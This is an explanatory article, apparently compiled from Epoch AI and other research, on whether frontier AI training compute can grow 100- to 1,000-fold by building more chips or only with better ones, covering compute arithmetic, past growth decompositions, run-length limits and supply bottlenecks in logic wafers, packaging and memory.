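# Can AI training compute grow 100 to 1,000 times by building more chips, or does it need better ones?

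## Training compute and the ways to increase it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train one artificial intelligence model. During training, software feeds the model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Developers have kept increasing training compute because larger training runs have generally produced better models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

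At that pace, the largest training run would be 100 times bigger in about three years and 1,000 times bigger in a little over four. The industry could get there by building more chip factories, more data centers, and more copies of existing chips, or by improving the chips so that each one does more computation. Companies do both at once, which makes it hard to see how far either would go alone.

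### The four factors

Engineers measure the total compute of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure the speed of a chip or other machine in FLOP/s, which means FLOP per second, but many writers use "FLOPs" for both. Training totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a 100-fold increase is two orders of magnitude and a 1,000-fold increase is three.

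This work runs on accelerators, chips specialized for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Their speeds differ widely, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI defines this unit as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022.

For any training run, the following identity holds:

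**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × duration**

Peak FLOP/s is the speed in the manufacturer's specification, which a chip would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. A real run reaches only a share of the peak, called utilization, because chips spend some of the time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Duration is the length of the run in seconds.

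The four factors multiply, so a hundredfold increase could come from many combinations of them, but two of them, utilization and duration, have little room to grow. Utilization cannot pass 100%, so a developer who starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and in practice much less. Duration has a softer limit. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a team that spends two years on one run risks losing to a team that starts later with better hardware and methods. Nine months is about 2.7 times as long as a 100-day run. Together, utilization and duration could therefore increase the compute of a 100-day run at 40% utilization by a factor of just under seven at most. The rest has to come from the number of chips and the speed of each, which together must grow by a factor of about 15 for a hundredfold increase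 and about 150 for a thousandfold one.

A chip's peak speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A comparison that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit FLOP can therefore be wrong by a factor of two for that reason alone.

### One run, the world's stock and yearly production

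Training compute is the amount of computation used in a single training run, which is different from the world's total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the computing power of all AI chips sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by then, so the average chip was about as powerful as an H100.

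Production is the amount that factories add to the stock of chips in a quarter or a year. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate applies to new sales, not to the stock or the largest training run. The largest training run can grow faster than both sales and the stock as long as one developer can claim a larger share of the chips or run them for longer.

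There is a lot of room to increase training compute by giving a single run a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI judges that the total was probably under half even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. Each developer also uses its chips to serve customers and test ideas. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A large data center doesn't necessarily host a large run either, because a site may run many jobs in parallel or serve several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes.

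### More chips or better chips

How accelerators are made determines what counts as building more chips and what counts as building better ones. A designer such as Nvidia spends a year or longer on a detailed blueprint. A factory then builds the circuits on a logic wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, by depositing, patterning and etching layers in hundreds of steps. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The finished wafer yields many rectangular dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can supply data to a computing die quickly. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's main version, the computing die of an H100 sits beside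 six memory stacks in a single unit. Assemblers mount the packaged accelerators in servers and the servers in racks, and an operator installs the racks in a data center with power, cooling and a network. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the manufacturing steps, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in production.

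Capacity expansion means making and running more copies of the same accelerator, which takes more wafer factories, memory plants, packaging lines, buildings and electricity. "Better chips" means a change in design or manufacturing process that gives more useful computation per chip, per watt or per dollar. The term is slightly loose because it covers packaging, memory and the links between chips as well as the computing die.

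Some cases sit close to the line:

- A new packaging line that turns out the existing package is capacity. A larger package, with room for more silicon or more memory, is a better chip, even if it comes out of the same building.
- Higher yield, meaning fewer defective dies per wafer, gives more copies of the same design, so it counts as capacity. Moving a design to a finer manufacturing process counts as better chips.
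- Faster links between accelerators count as better chips, although their benefit may show up in the utilization factor and leave peak speed unchanged.
- Longer runs and better training software belong to neither route. The same goes for a switch to lower precision on a chip that already supports it. Adding fast low-precision circuits to a new chip is an improvement in the chip.

When a company fills its next data center with a newer accelerator already on sale, its compute rises partly because it has more chips and partly because each is faster, even though it hasn't developed a new chip itself. This is the most common case and the most awkward to analyze, because the two effects have to be separated. For example, Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs by their supplier, Broadcom, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the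 computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. With the same mix of chips, the growth in units would have raised computing power by only 65%, so the rest of the doubling came from an improvement in the average chip by a factor of about 1.2 (1.65 × 1.2 ≈ 2).

H100-equivalents are useful for adding up different chips, but a faster chip raises the count just as an extra chip does. This makes it hard to tell from any growth figure in this unit whether the growth came from more chips or better ones.

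### What a fixed chip would take

Suppose, then, that accelerators stop improving altogether. How many would a much larger run need?

Take one H100-equivalent with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is roughly the H100's speed at 16-bit precision. Let the utilization be 40% and the run last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chip then delivers

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

In its mid-2026 summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the assumptions above, reaching that total in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100-equivalents, though xAI may have used a cluster of a different size. A run 100 times larger, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would need about 14.5 million H100-equivalents for the same 100 days, and a run 1,000 times larger would need about 145 million.

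Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, gives a rough idea of the power and money needed. The same summary lists it with computing power of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) and capital costs of $35 billion, or about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At those rates, the hundredfold run on fixed chips would need about 23 GW and $0.7 trillion, and the thousandfold run about 230 GW and $7 trillion. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overheads, so the hundredfold run would take slightly more power than all of them together, and the thousandfold run about eleven times their combined capacity.

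The 145,000 H100-equivalents in the Grok 4 calculation are about 0.7% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025. A hundredfold larger run would take about 72% of that stock. In theory, someone who controlled nearly all of these chips could have attempted it without building a new factory. Nobody does, and the chips are scattered over many sites and owners, but part of a hundredfold increase can still come from concentrating existing chips. A thousandfold increase would need about seven times the whole stock, so the difference would have to come from new production or better hardware.

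Some of this concentration has already happened. According to Epoch AI's more recent figures, the largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If SpaceXAI stopped all other work there and ran a single training job for 100 days at 40% utilization, the run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the training compute of Grok 4.

This arithmetic is a scaling exercise, not a forecast, and several of its inputs could change the answer by a factor of two or more.

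Lowering numerical precision is the most obvious way to get more compute from each chip. At 8 bits an H100 has a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, almost exactly double its 16-bit speed, so a run entirely at 8 bits would need about 7 million H100-equivalents for the hundredfold case and 73 million for the thousandfold one. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, which also works at 16 bits for chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, put the ratio for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4. At that ratio, one H100-equivalent of Rubin, counted at 8 bits, would provide less than half of an H100's 16-bit speed.

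The length of the training run matters about as much. Extending it from 100 days to nine months would reduce the requirement to about 5.4 million H100-equivalents for a 100-fold increase and 54 million for a 1,000-fold increase. One reason to keep runs short is that a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If chips stopped improving, the rival could still gain from better algorithms, so longer runs would become more practical, but their length would still be limited.

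The choice of site affects the power figure. In the more recent data, New Carlisle has grown to 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. The hundredfold run would need about 18 GW of IT power at New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing capacity, and about 12 GW at Colossus 2's. Part of the gap may be error, since Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But Amazon equips its sites with its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI relies mainly on Nvidia's, and different chips do different amounts of arithmetic per watt. Using the newest site as the baseline could therefore bring better chips into a calculation meant to exclude them.

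The weakest assumption may be the 40% utilization. That figure is plausible for existing clusters, but the example applies it to clusters ten and a hundred times larger than any single site in operation, which assumes that adding machines doesn't lower utilization. The cost per chip may not hold at that scale either. If factories make 20 or 200 times as many chips, prices may fall with volume, or shortages of components and electricity may push them up.

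### A hundred times what?

All of these numbers scale with the starting point, which is uncertain because AI developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. "Largest known run" therefore means the largest run whose compute outsiders have been able to estimate.

In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave up some of that secrecy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its raw models predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set performance records. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders generally overestimate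 how much compute Claude takes to train, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). As backslashN pointed out, the Claude totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, so the low figure does not come from leaving that stage out.

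A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth the size of Grok 4's, so scaling it up by a given multiple takes a fifth as much of every resource. A hundredfold increase from 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, only about twice what Colossus 2 already holds. A thousandfold increase reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, twice the hundredfold target measured from Grok 4. Two people using these different baselines could therefore disagree about whether the industry needs to grow 100 or 1,000 times while having machines of similar size in mind.

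The error could also be in the other direction. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and Nesov noted that it is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guessed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. Even a well-informed outside commenter's guess can change a lot in a day. Nesov had just lowered this one from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 8-bit precision in response to Anthropic's news.

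| Starting point | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (upper bound for most 2026 Claude models, Kaplan) | 2.9 million H100-equivalents, 4.5 GW, $0.14 trillion | 29 million, 45 GW, $1.4 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, Epoch AI) | 14.5 million, 23 GW, $0.7 trillion | 145 million, 230 GW, $7 trillion |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run) | 43 million, 68 GW, $2.2 trillion | 430 million, 680 GW, $22 trillion |

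All three rows use the same fixed chip, 100 days, 40% utilization and New Carlisle's power and cost.

Grok 4 is the best baseline for the largest runs. Kaplan's figure describes most of one company's models, and McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, so the figure is not a good measure of the industry's largest runs. Nesov's figure is for a model that does not exist yet. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of 15, which is more than the factor of ten between the two targets, so a claim that capacity expansion can or cannot deliver "1,000 times" means little without a stated baseline.

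## What past growth in training compute was made of

Training compute has already grown more than a thousandfold in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 1,600-fold increase in five years, or about 4.2 times a year. More chips, faster chips and longer runs all contributed.

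### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI has tried to separate the three contributions. It took the notable models in its database, excluded those fine-tuned from an existing model, and kept the 63 published since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor over time, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. It repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results depended on which models were included.

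| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Duration of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The three medians multiply to about 3.6, less than the directly measured 4.17, because some data is missing. Developers may disclose the length of a run but not the number of chips, so each median is based on a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, close to the direct measurement.

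The shares in the last column come from logarithms because the factors multiply. In a typical year the number of chips rose by 69%, duration by 53% and chip speed by 41%. Those percentages add up to 163%, but the product of the three rose by 265%, and there is no obvious way to divide up the difference. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

**log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41 = log 3.65**

Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of the total growth in training compute. If growth is steady, the share is the same over one year or ten.

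In a hundredfold increase in compute with this composition, the number of chips rises about 6.5 times, duration 4.5 times and chip speed 3.4 times. These increases multiply, so a 40% share doesn't mean that more chips alone would have delivered 40 of every 100 times. The record includes a thousandfold increase in compute, but with this composition the number of chips rises only about 16 times in an increase of that size.

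Epoch AI tested how much its choices affected the results. Using the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10 made no statistically significant difference, although the share of growth that came from using more chips rose to 48% for the top 5, so the largest runs may have relied more on adding chips. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. Chip speed rises in steps as new generations arrive, but fitting a stepped trend gave much the same annual rate as fitting a smooth one. Utilization seems to have improved by about 1.1 times a year, which would make it 7% of total growth, but only 22 models had usable figures, and Epoch AI left it out.

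Epoch AI rated each chip at the numerical precision that the developer used, or probably used, in training, so it counted the gain from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit training as an increase in chip speed.

The total is less certain than its interval suggests. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, but this excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems whose training consisted mostly of simulated games. With them included, the best fit was a factor of 3.3 a year.

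### The machines behind the runs

More chips and better chips contributed about equally to the growth in performance of leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they first came into operation. Peak performance at 16-bit precision grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (90% intervals 1.5–1.8 and 1.5–1.7).

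At the start of the dataset, in 2019, the leading machine was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. At the end, in March 2025, it was xAI's original Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had seven times as many chips and 57 times the performance, so its average chip was about eight times as fast.

Epoch AI's result includes the duration of training runs, which has no equivalent in the supercomputer data. Without duration, Epoch AI's other two factors multiply to growth of about 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.5 for supercomputers. Chip numbers then account for 60% of the growth, compared with 50% for supercomputers, a difference within the error bars. The supercomputer data are also limited. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

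A bigger problem is that some of the growth attributed to better chips in the 50–50 split came from more expensive ones. New accelerators tend to cost more and draw more power than the ones they replace. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs by a factor of 2.0, both faster than the number of chips. If we count dollars or watts instead of chips, about 70% of the growth in performance came from using more money or power, and only about 30% from getting more performance per dollar or watt.

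### Why duration will stop contributing

A third of past growth came from longer runs, and this is the part least likely to continue. The economic argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget who must finish training by time *T* and has to decide when to buy chips and start. Waiting means better chips for the same money, but less time to use them. If computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run that starts at time *S* performs an amount of computation proportional to

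**e^(gS) × (T − S).**

This is largest when the length of the run, *L* = *T − S*, equals 1/*g*. A short delay raises the output of the whole run at rate *g* but shortens the run at rate 1/*L*, and the two effects balance when *L* = 1/*g*.

Anything else that improves while the developer waits adds to *g* and shortens the best run. Sevilla and colleagues got a limit of 3.6 years with hardware progress alone, at the rate they estimated in 2022. Adding better algorithms reduced the limit to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well reduced it to 6.5 months. A developer who can install new chips partway through a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. A case added to the article in May 2026 gives a limit of 10.2 months for that developer.

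Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. It assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35, which gives *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and a limit of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, a little slower than in the broader sample above. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

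Most of *g* now comes from algorithms. If chips stopped improving, the same formula would give a run length of 1/ln 3 years, or about 10.9 months, which is only slightly longer.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares the 2022 model with 95 past runs and finds that developers mostly don't behave as the model assumes. The average run used a GPU that was two and a half years out of date and cost about twice as much per unit of computation as the best available. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run ends, which the model doesn't account for. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the model's limit on run length. An Epoch AI researcher later replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against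 the downside of releasing late, but that a limit of roughly a year should still hold while progress stays this fast.

That seems right, although the model is a poor description of how developers choose the length of a run, and the nine-month figure is uncertain. A precise figure isn't needed, because going from 8.6 months to the top of Epoch AI's range would multiply compute by only 1.65, once, and the target is 100 or 1,000. Once runs stop getting longer, sustaining compute growth of 4.2 times a year with chips improving 1.4 times a year would require the number of chips per run to grow about 3 times a year instead of 1.7. Epoch AI suggests that developers could respond by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several of them.

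### How long 100 times would take

If a factor multiplies by *r* each year, it reaches *M* times its starting value after ln *M* / ln *r* years. The table uses the rounded rates from Epoch AI's decomposition.

| What keeps growing | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers only (1.7× a year) | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Chip speed only (1.4×) | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| Both | 5.3 | 8.0 |
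| Both, plus a single extension from 100 days to nine months | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Both, with duration also growing 1.5× a year | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The last row assumes the past trend continues, in which case runs would exceed the duration limit. A run that lasts 100 days today would last about 430 days once compute had grown a hundredfold, and two and a half years once it had grown a thousandfold.

If past growth continues from Grok 4 in July 2025, the increase in chip numbers alone would produce a training run 100 times larger in early 2034 and one 1,000 times larger in mid-2038. If chips also keep improving, those dates move up to late 2030 and mid-2033. On this extrapolation, more chips would be enough without better ones, but the thousandfold run would come five years later. The dates are rough because Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip numbers ranges from 1.5 to 1.91 times a year. With chip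 numbers alone, the hundredfold run would take 11.4 years at the slower rate and 7.1 at the faster one.

Pilz and colleagues made a similar projection for machines. On their trends, the leading system of June 2030 would have 100 times the performance of Colossus with only ten times as many chips. Construction has since run ahead of them. They projected 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, already put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million. (The comparison is loose, because the two count H100-equivalents at different precisions.)

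### Would developers have bought as many chips if chips had not improved?

The first row of the table is based on the assumption that chip numbers would grow just as fast if chips stopped improving. The growth rate it uses comes from a period when chips were improving quickly.

Some of the 40% of growth that Epoch AI attributes to chip numbers may be due to better chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle in which investment paid for better infrastructure, which produced more capable AI, which attracted users and further investment. Better chips were part of that cycle. Without them, matching Colossus would have taken about 1.6 million V100s, and perhaps nobody would have paid for such a machine.

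But better chips could also have slowed the growth in chip numbers. Spending on leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while chip numbers grew by only 1.6 because newer chips were more expensive. If chip design and price had stayed fixed while budgets grew as they did, developers could have bought 1.9 times as many chips each year. At that rate, chip numbers alone would increase compute 100 times in 7.2 years and 1,000 times in 10.8. We can't use a regression to determine which effect is larger, because chip numbers and chip speed rose together throughout the period. We would need to know what factories can produce and what buyers would pay, and this data includes neither.

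### The gap after early 2025

It is also unclear whether the trend has held. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI's table of compute estimates up to September 2025 has no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, any Claude 4 model or any Gemini 2 model. The most recent part of the trend therefore depends on the only three entries above 10²⁶ FLOP, which are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

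If the largest training run kept growing 4.2 times a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth slowed, or someone did a larger run whose compute outsiders could not estimate.

Some evidence suggests that growth in training compute has slowed, at least among the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. OpenAI had found that extra training in reasoning after pretraining, the main training stage, could match the performance of a model with roughly ten times as much pretraining. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary, since the gains that took little compute would run out. Kaplan's statement that most Claude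 models of 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that the slowdown has lasted longer, at least at Anthropic.

A shortage of hardware doesn't explain the pause. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. Developers choose how many of their chips to use in a run, and they have been giving final runs a small part of their fleets. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax.

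The number of chips per run could grow much faster than 1.7 times a year for a while if a developer gave up experiments for one enormous run. It could also grow faster because the leading developers are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Neither can go on for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80% of it, and from then on their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply.

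## How fast chip production is growing and what limits it

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing fast, though more slowly than the compute of the leading developers. Juniewicz and You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping its new Rubin chips, but its accounts up to July 2026 included no revenue from them.

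In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The later figure of 20.2 million covers sales through the end of 2025, including about 4 million in the last quarter. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025, so sales that year were about 13.5 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, they will reach about 34 million, and the stock will end the year at about 54 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports a similar annual growth in computing capacity of 2.6-fold.

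An older estimate, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is higher, at 3.3 times a year since 2022. Emberson measured total capacity and included the surge of 2023, while Juniewicz and You measured new sales since 2024. When sales grow by a constant factor each year, total capacity gradually approaches the same growth rate, so the lower figure is a better guide to the next few years.

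Some of the chips in these totals are not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price. For example, it estimates that the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 was between $22,000 and $30,000.

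Outsiders can check Epoch AI's model against one set of totals that Nvidia has released. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, which is a good result for a method that takes its prices from press reports.

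Estimating TPU production takes more steps. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, most of which were TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost, assuming that profit makes up about 60% of the price. It estimates that the seventh-generation TPU costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays around $12,000 for it.

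The estimates for Amazon were the least reliable. Epoch AI first estimated from satellite images and other evidence about data centers that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database have a 90% interval from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The database leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

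Growth rates are more reliable than totals. If Epoch AI's price estimates were all 20% too high every year, its chip counts would be too low, but their growth rate would be correct. Errors that change over time, such as a wrong estimate of how much more a Blackwell costs than a Hopper, would distort the growth rate.

### More silicon or faster silicon

Growth of 2.5 times a year in H100-equivalents comes from both more chips and better ones. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) provides the clearest recent data for separating the two. The computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of units rose 65%. Measured in logarithms, as in Epoch AI's analysis of training runs, the rise in units accounted for 72% of the doubling. These figures cover one quarter at one supplier, during a switch to more powerful chips.

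Amazon's Trainium2 is an almost pure example of growth through added capacity, because the chip's design stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that shipments rose from 210,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth, or about 17% a quarter. At that rate, shipments would grow nearly 1.9 times in a year. However, Amazon disclosed only the cumulative total, which Epoch AI divided among the quarters with the help of an analyst's chart, so the smooth growth is partly an assumption.

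The amount of silicon is a better measure of the industry's total production than the number of chips. A Blackwell GPU contains two large computing dies, so it takes up more of a factory's output than an H100. It counts as a better chip, but some of its extra speed comes from using more silicon.

Epoch AI's component data make it possible to count wafers instead. The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 7.1% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025, while total supply rose from about 2.5 million wafers to 3.8 million. Their use therefore grew 2.2 times, from roughly 177,000 wafers to 383,000. Sales of computing power grew 2.7 times over the same period, so each wafer yielded about 1.25 times as much computing power as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 80% of the growth in computing power came from using more wafers.

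This split is rough because the wafer count includes unsold chips, such as the about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025. Without them, the gain per wafer would be somewhat larger. Nvidia also moved that year between two generations made with closely related manufacturing processes, and a switch to a finer process should raise the output of each wafer by more.

Better chips account for more of the growth in a similar calculation based on dollars. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computation per dollar each year. At these rates, computing power grows about 2.2 times a year, with a third of that growth coming from more computation per dollar.

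### Logic, packaging and memory

AI chips need logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and chipmakers cannot make up for a shortage of one with more of the other two. In a revised estimate, Epoch AI puts the four largest AI chip designers' share of world supply in 2025 at 87% of CoWoS packaging, 90% of HBM and only 10% of advanced logic wafers (the 3 nm to 5 nm generations). Most of the other advanced logic wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined.

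These shares put a ceiling on how far AI chip production could rise if the designers took over all existing capacity and nobody built any more. If the designers use a share *s* of an input, then taking all of it multiplies their supply by 1/*s*. With a fixed chip design, output can rise only as far as the scarcest input allows:

**maximum increase = the smallest of 1/*s*(logic), 1/*s*(packaging) and 1/*s*(HBM)**

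| Input | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Increase from taking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10–12% | 8 to 10 times |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 1.15 times |
| HBM | 90% | 1.1 times |

Even if the industry diverted every advanced wafer from phones and PCs to AI chips, the remaining packaging and memory would allow it to make only about 10% more of them. That figure is generous, because some of the remainder was already in use. Epoch AI says it includes purchases by designers it doesn't track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, as well as unused capacity, components in storage and errors in the estimates.

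If packaging and memory could catch up, the world's existing advanced fabs could make enough computing dies, on 2025 designs, for a training run with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute. Eight times the 2025 output would be about 108 million H100-equivalents a year. A run with 100 times Grok 4's compute would need 14.5 million, and the thousandfold run would need 145 million. Making the chips for the larger run would take about 16 months at that rate, and nobody else would get advanced chips meanwhile. Packaging that much silicon would take close to 400,000 CoWoS wafers a month, over seven times TSMC's average capacity in 2025.

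The ceiling for logic is actually less than eightfold. AI data centers also need processors and networking chips, which come partly from the same fabs, so not every wafer can go to accelerators. The newest accelerators are also moving to 3 nm, which made up only 1.4 million of the 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025. If all 383,000 of the four designers' wafers had been 3 nm, they would have used 27% of the 3 nm supply, and taking the rest would have multiplied their own supply by less than four. Each 3 nm wafer provides more computation than an older one, but moving to 3 nm leaves the designers less capacity to take from others.

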